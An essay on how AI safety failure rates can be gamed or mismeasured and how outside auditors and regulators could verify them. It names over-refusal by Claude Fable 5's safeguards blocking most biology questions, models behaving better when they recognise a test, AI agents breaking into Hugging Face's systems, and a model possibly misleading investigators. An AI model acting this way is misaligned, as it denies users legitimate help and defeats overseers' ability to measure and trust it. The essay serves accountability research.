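A model that has trained on a test's questions may learn to handle those questions without becoming safer on others. Training on test questions has happened by accident. Anthropic published a review of part of the August risk report by one of its own models, Mythos 5. According to The Next Web's account of the review, a mechanism for keeping certain data out of training had failed repeatedly, and some evaluations had leaked into the training data. Deliberate training on a safety test remains only a possibility. A developer could also produce a misleading score without intending to, by fixing every jailbreak in its test set and then reporting its score on the same set. The fixes would be real, but the score would be a poor guide to how the model handles new jailbreaks.

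If a company switches to a grader that misses more failures, its reported failure rate will fall even though the chatbot is the same. Published scores have already shifted after rescoring. An apparent gain in how GPT-5 handled self-harm conversations disappeared a few weeks later, though the cause could have been the test, the grader or chance. Deliberately choosing a weaker grader is only a possibility, but companies have a motive to do it because careful measurement makes them look worse.

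A disclosed failure rate would be too low if the model recognised the test and behaved better than usual. AI models sometimes do this without anyone intending it, whereas Volkswagen had to write software to recognise an emissions test.

### What Fable 5's refusals hid in the average

A developer can also reduce missed harms by refusing too much. Anthropic did this openly with Claude Fable 5, whose safeguards triggered in under 5% of sessions at launch but blocked almost every biology question. According to Anthropic, the alternative was to delay the release for weeks or months while it refined the classifier.

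Independent testers found large differences between tasks that the overall average did not show. Vals AI scored Fable 5 twice, once with a weaker model answering whatever the safeguards blocked, and once with every refusal counted as a failure. Counting refusals as failures lowered the score on a broad index of tasks only from 75.1% to 74.9%. On a set of graduate-level science questions, it lowered the score from 93% to 56% and the model's rank from second to 94th. *Claude Fable 5’s Benchmark Problems* reports that the safeguards intervened on about 8% of tasks in one outside index and about 35% in another.

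The August 2026 update cut biology fallbacks to a weaker model by about 85%, but questions about virology, toxicology and molecular design still trigger them, so professional biologists cannot yet rely on the main model. Anthropic published no matching figure for harmful requests that the safeguards miss, so readers cannot tell whether more of these now get through.

Disclosing how often a safeguard misses harmful requests, but not how often it blocks harmless ones, would be just as misleading. Suppose a classifier misses 5% of harmful requests and wrongly blocks 0.1% of harmless ones. Its developer lowers the threshold for blocking, and it now misses 1% but wrongly blocks 10%. The classifier is no better at telling harmful requests from harmless ones, yet anyone shown only the failure rate would conclude that safety had improved fivefold. With both figures, a reader can see that the developer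 reduced the failure rate by blocking a hundred times as many harmless requests.

### Not looking

A company that does not look for failures will not find any. From May 2025 to April 2026, Anthropic's biological-weapons classifiers did not run on any traffic from the platforms where contractors give feedback on its models. About 50,000 people had access and generated around 133 million exchanges. The setting that turned off the blocking also turned off the logging, so anyone who counted the classifiers' alerts on that traffic would have found none.

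Anthropic later had a model review everything the contractors and staff had typed during those months. It flagged 1,197 transcripts as high risk. Of these, 757 came from Anthropic's own teams and 378 came from exercises in which people were supposed to attack the model. Staff read the remaining 62 and found no clearly concerning misuse, though a few were potentially dual-use.

Nothing in The Next Web's account suggests that Anthropic turned off the logging to improve a figure, and the company disclosed the gap itself. But Anthropic's February 2026 risk report rated the risk from its models as very low while the gap was still open. The company has since corrected that rating to low, and it thinks the discovery makes it more likely that other such unknown gaps exist.

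A failure rate calculated from the logs would have left this traffic out of both the numerator and the denominator. To expose such gaps, a developer could also report coverage, the share of all traffic on which its safeguards and logging were running. The traffic total would have to come from an independent source, such as server records, because the safeguards log only the traffic they process.

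### What surgeons did when states published death rates

The best evidence on how people respond to a published failure rate comes from heart surgery. In 1990, New York began publishing hospitals' death rates after coronary bypass operations, and it later added rates for individual surgeons. Pennsylvania followed in 1992. Surgeons could improve their death rate by operating better or by declining the sickest patients.

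Both states tried to allow for how sick the patients were. New York's method was

adjusted death rate = (actual deaths ÷ expected deaths) × state average

where the expected deaths depend on the patients' ages and illnesses. If four of a surgeon's patients die when the model predicted five deaths, and the state average is 3%, the adjusted rate is 2.4%. But if the surgeon's hospital records more of the patients' other illnesses, the prediction might rise to six, and the adjusted rate falls to 2.0% with the same four deaths. Jesse Green and Neil Wintfeld found in 1995 that the recorded share of New York bypass patients with chronic lung disease had risen from 6.9% to 17.4% in two years. Hospitals may have been correcting earlier omissions, but the patients themselves can't have changed that fast.

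In *Is More Information Better?* (2003), David Dranove, Daniel Kessler, Mark McClellan and Mark Satterthwaite looked for changes in which patients had surgery. They used Medicare records from 1987 to 1994 to compare elderly heart patients in New York and Pennsylvania with those in other states. Their main advance was to follow everyone admitted with a heart attack, including people who never had a bypass. If surgeons were turning away the sickest patients, the harm would appear in this wider group even as the death rate after surgery improved.

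Dranove and his co-authors found that bypass surgery shifted towards healthier patients once the states published the rates. One benefit was that sicker patients became more likely to go to the hospitals best equipped to treat them. Overall, though, spending rose and health outcomes worsened, especially for sicker patients. They concluded that the report cards had reduced patients' welfare, at least in the short run. The shift towards healthier patients fits a survey by Eric Schneider and Arnold Epstein, published in 1996, in which 63% of Pennsylvania heart surgeons said they had become less willing to operate on the most severely ill patients.

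Other studies were more favorable. Eric Peterson and colleagues reported in 1998 that the death rate within 30 days of a bypass fell by 33% among elderly New Yorkers between 1987 and 1992, compared with 19% nationally. They found no sign that patients had lost access to surgery. David Cutler, Robert Huckman and Mary Beth Landrum found in 2004 that New York hospitals flagged for high death rates lost about a tenth of their bypass patients in the following year, and that their adjusted death rates later improved. Jonathan Kolstad found in 2013 that Pennsylvania surgeons improved mainly because they learned how they compared with their peers, which had about four times as much effect as the prospect of losing patients.

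Both findings can be true, since some surgeons improved and some became choosier about patients. The balance probably varied by place and over time. Kolstad's result suggests that measurement can help even if customers never read the figures, while Dranove's suggests that the figures can leave out the patients surgeons turn away.

A chatbot developer could, hypothetically, select its cases in a similar way. A chatbot that ended every conversation at the first hint of distress would have few long, difficult conversations to mishandle, and its failure rate in those that remained would look very low. The remedy is to copy Dranove's method and count everyone who brought up suicide, including users the chatbot cut off or referred elsewhere.

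### Rules that make gaming harder

A regulator could require developers to register their metrics before testing a model. Each developer would file the set of cases, the grader, the definition of failure, the number of attempts and any planned exclusions. It could then no longer pick the best of 27 results, because everyone would know which version it had promised to test.

Medical trials offer some evidence that this works. In 2015, Robert Kaplan and Veronica Irvin found that 17 of 30 large heart-disease trials funded by a US government institute and published before 2000 had reported a significant benefit on their main outcome. Around 2000, researchers began registering their main outcome in advance, and only two of the 25 later trials reported a benefit. Other things changed in those years, so registration may not explain the whole drop. Someone also has to enforce registration. When Ben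 Goldacre and colleagues compared 67 trials in leading medical journals with their registrations or plans, only nine had reported their outcomes correctly.

AI tests go out of date faster than medical ones, so developers would need to be able to amend a registration. They would have to record the change and the reason for it before seeing the results.

To detect training on the test, an outside body can keep some cases secret (a held-out test) and compare the model's failure rate on them with its rate on public practice cases. If a model fails 1% of 1,000 practice cases and 4% of 1,000 equally difficult secret ones, the gap is more than four times its standard error, so chance is a very unlikely explanation. But to test a model that runs on the developer's computers, the testers have to send the secret questions there. The ARC Prize Foundation, which runs a well-known test of abstract reasoning,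 declined to test Fable 5 on its private questions because Anthropic would have kept them for 30 days. A law that relied on secret tests would therefore need rules on how developers handle the questions.

Publishing the over-refusal rate alongside the failure rate addresses excessive refusal only if both rates describe the same version with the same settings. Otherwise a company could measure the failure rate with its safeguards at their strictest and the over-refusal rate with them relaxed.

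Some laws already penalize false statements. California's SB 53 bars developers from making materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, with an exception for reasonable statements made in good faith. It allows fines of up to $1 million per violation, which is less than 0.2% of a year's revenue for a company large enough to face the act's strictest duties. Stelling and colleagues add that it remains unclear what would count as violating a company's own framework. Lawmakers could follow American securities law, which requires chief executives to personally certify their companies' accounts. Penalties of any size would deter lies more than they would deter selective measurement, because most of the methods described above require no false statement.

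### How much an auditor would have to read

An outside audit could detect both lies and careless measurement, and it need not be large. Suppose a developer reviews 10,000 conversations about self-harm and reports 20 failures, or 0.2%, but the true number is 100. The other 80 are among the 9,980 conversations that it marked as acceptable. An auditor who rereads 500 of those at random will find at least one missed failure about 98% of the time:

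1 − (1 − 80/9,980)^500 ≈ 0.98

If the developer had missed only ten failures, the same audit would find none of them about 60% of the time. A modest audit can therefore expose a rate that is five times too low but will often miss one that is a third too low. The auditor must draw the sample from the complete records, since a sample chosen by the developer could leave out the worst conversations.

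*Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) defines auditing as rigorous outside verification of a developer's safety and security claims, based on deep and secure access to non-public information. It proposes four levels of assurance, from a time-limited audit of a system to continuous checking designed to withstand deception by the company. It argues that even the best current assessments lack features that are standard in older industries, including extensive use of non-public information.

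### Transluce and METR

Transluce's mental-health tests, for which three developers gave it special access, are among the most open examples of outside checking. Transluce published a template of the legal agreements it signed and disclosed the conditions that might affect its independence. It also released its simulated conversations and over a million of its automated judgements, so other researchers can regrade the conversations without any company's permission. It could publish the conversations because the users were simulated, but an auditor of real conversations could not do the same without exposing people's private lives.

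METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, has reviewed several of Anthropic's risk reports. The reviews cover dangers such as automated research and sabotage by AI models, not safeguard failure rates. They still show what a reviewer can find with different kinds of access. For METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), Anthropic gave METR redacted and unredacted drafts. In March 2026, METR (2026) agreed with Anthropic that the risk of catastrophe from misaligned actions by Claude Opus 4.6 was very low but not negligible. However, it considered several supporting claims weak, and its confidence came partly from the model's weeks of public use without a major incident.

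In May, METR (2026) was more critical of the section of Anthropic's February report on automated research. It found that Anthropic had counted a missing answer in a staff survey as a negative one, and that the survey was too small and too coarse to reveal much about the overall risk. METR still agreed that the risk was very low, but it relied on other evidence that had appeared since the model's release and judged the report's own evidence inadequate. Anthropic planned to revise the report in response. METR published reviews of both versions and advised readers to use the first. This prevents a company from fixing its mistakes and then showing the public only the favourable second review.

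That review did not cover biological weapons, and the gap in Anthropic's classifiers was still open when the February report came out. Auditing one section of a report does not guarantee that the other sections are reliable.

A reviewer's access matters as much as its skill. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, worked from the August report alone. Anthropic had the right to veto or redact their review, though it made no redactions. Mythos 5 reviewed the draft report with access to internal messages, documents and code. In 24 minutes it identified an incident that Anthropic had redacted in full, and rated that incident among the most informative about the models' alignment. A company's model is hardly an independent judge of that company's models, as the review acknowledged. But Mythos 5 could compare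 the report with the underlying record, while METR's reviewers could check only the report's reasoning.

### How independent the evaluators are

In October 2026, Anthropic began giving a METR team access similar to an employee's. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) states that evaluators need expertise and independence and should not hold equity in the company they assess. Anthropic also works with SecureBio and the consulting firm Accenture.

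An auditor with deeper access may be able to publish less of its evidence. In METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, to avoid helping other developers speed up their work. METR could still publish its main conclusions and disclose that they depended on redacted material. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), which covered Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, omitted nothing important to its conclusions except where noted. Redactions should be less of a problem for a failure rate, because an auditor can confirm a percentage without revealing how the company trains its models.

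SE Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, doubts that METR can act as a check, arguing that it is too close to Anthropic, has too few staff, and has no authority that the company can't revoke. He quotes METR's disclosure that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it works from a shared research centre that hosts some of those employees. He thinks the independence rules for financial auditors would probably disqualify METR. The May review is evidence that METR will publish an unwelcome finding, but it does not answer the point about authority, since an evaluator that depends on a company's invitation can lose its access after such a finding.

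Evaluators may also rely on resources from the companies they investigate. METR's investigation of the agents that broke into Hugging Face's systems used about $400,000 of computing credits that OpenAI supplied free, according to The Next Web's *California is deciding who may verify AI* (2026). The investigators used GPT-5.6 Sol to read the records of about 1,200 agents and more than 70,000 messages. A version of that model had taken part in the attack, and they could not rule out that the model had misled them. A levy on all developers could fund such work without making an evaluator depend on the company it is investigating.

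### Proposals for official verification

At the end of August 2026 California's legislature passed SB 813, which would require a state agency to certify independent organisations to test advanced AI models by January 2028. The EU appointed a scientific panel of 60 independent experts in June. If the panel finds that a model poses a concrete risk across the EU, it can issue an alert that allows the European Commission to investigate. A third of its members can also ask the Commission to demand documents from a developer, while METR has no comparable power.

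Another kind of review would check whether a company had followed its own safety framework, but such a review can only be as strict as the framework itself. Stelling and colleagues found that many commitments use phrases such as "may consider" or "as appropriate", which make it hard to show that a company broke them. The median framework scored 18% against their criteria, and seven of the 12 companies scored zero on internal audit. The criteria came partly from aviation and nuclear power, which have had decades to develop their methods, so low scores for a young industry are unsurprising. Still, a reviewer would find it much easier to test a promise to measure failures in a specified way each quarter than a promise to manage risk appropriately.

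The Center for Democracy and Technology, an American advocacy group, warns in *Getting Third-Party AI Assessment Right* (2026) that outside assessment, if badly designed, could also do damage by neglecting the harms that affect people most or by protecting companies more than the public. A certificate might, for example, cover help with biological weapons but not conversations about suicide, and the company could still advertise it as proof of safety.

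*Trust but Verify* (Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, November 2026) gives advice on putting SB 53 into practice. It describes the law as a bargain in which companies design their own safety practices and disclose the evidence, while government bodies gain the power to check it. It argues that California needs to strengthen its system for evaluating models, ensure that it receives enough information about serious incidents, and decide how much detail to require in safety frameworks. So far the state has relied more on trusting companies than on checking their evidence, since SB 53 requires no outside audit.

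Independent experts may be hard to find. Since working on the Carnegie report, one of its writers has joined Anthropic, another has joined the California office that receives incident reports, and one of its advisers has joined OpenAI. This shows how few people have the relevant skills and how readily they move between companies, research groups and government, though it does not suggest that the report's advice was biased. Rules on how soon evaluators may join a company they have assessed would help, but they would also make evaluators harder to recruit.

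### The OpenAI dismissals

Evaluators also depend on a company's employees to tell them where to look. In October 2026 OpenAI confirmed that it had fired three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni. ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026) gives both sides' accounts of the dispute.

OpenAI called the matter a "breach of trust". It said that an investigation had found the three violated clear policies on handling sensitive information, and that the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out". It did not say publicly what they had done. A week earlier, Tech Times UK's *OpenAI Fires Three Researchers Over Alleged Sharing of Sensitive Information* (2026) had cited reports that some material may have gone to an outside AI safety organisation.

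The three dismissed researchers accused OpenAI of putting its corporate interests before safety. Korbak said the company told him he was dismissed because of how he had communicated with METR, which OpenAI had brought in to investigate the Hugging Face incident. He said that talking to METR was his job and that he received no further explanation. According to the researchers' letter to OpenAI's safety oversight groups, Balesni had been working with other companies to keep AI systems possible to monitor, and had removed sensitive details from material before sharing it. The researchers feared that the way OpenAI communicated about their dismissals had discouraged open disagreement about safety. They urged the company to keep its promise to let in outside safety monitors.

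The public evidence does not show which account is right. A company can invite an evaluator in and still legitimately limit what staff may share, and an employee can break those limits while trying to help. But if other employees believe they could be fired for speaking to an evaluator, they will share less, whatever the real reason for these dismissals.

SB 53 protects only certain safety staff who report a serious danger or a breach of the act to the state's attorney general, a federal authority or a responsible person within the company. It does not cover reports to outside evaluators. If lawmakers want evaluators to verify failure rates, they would need to set out what employees may tell evaluators and protect the employees who share that information.
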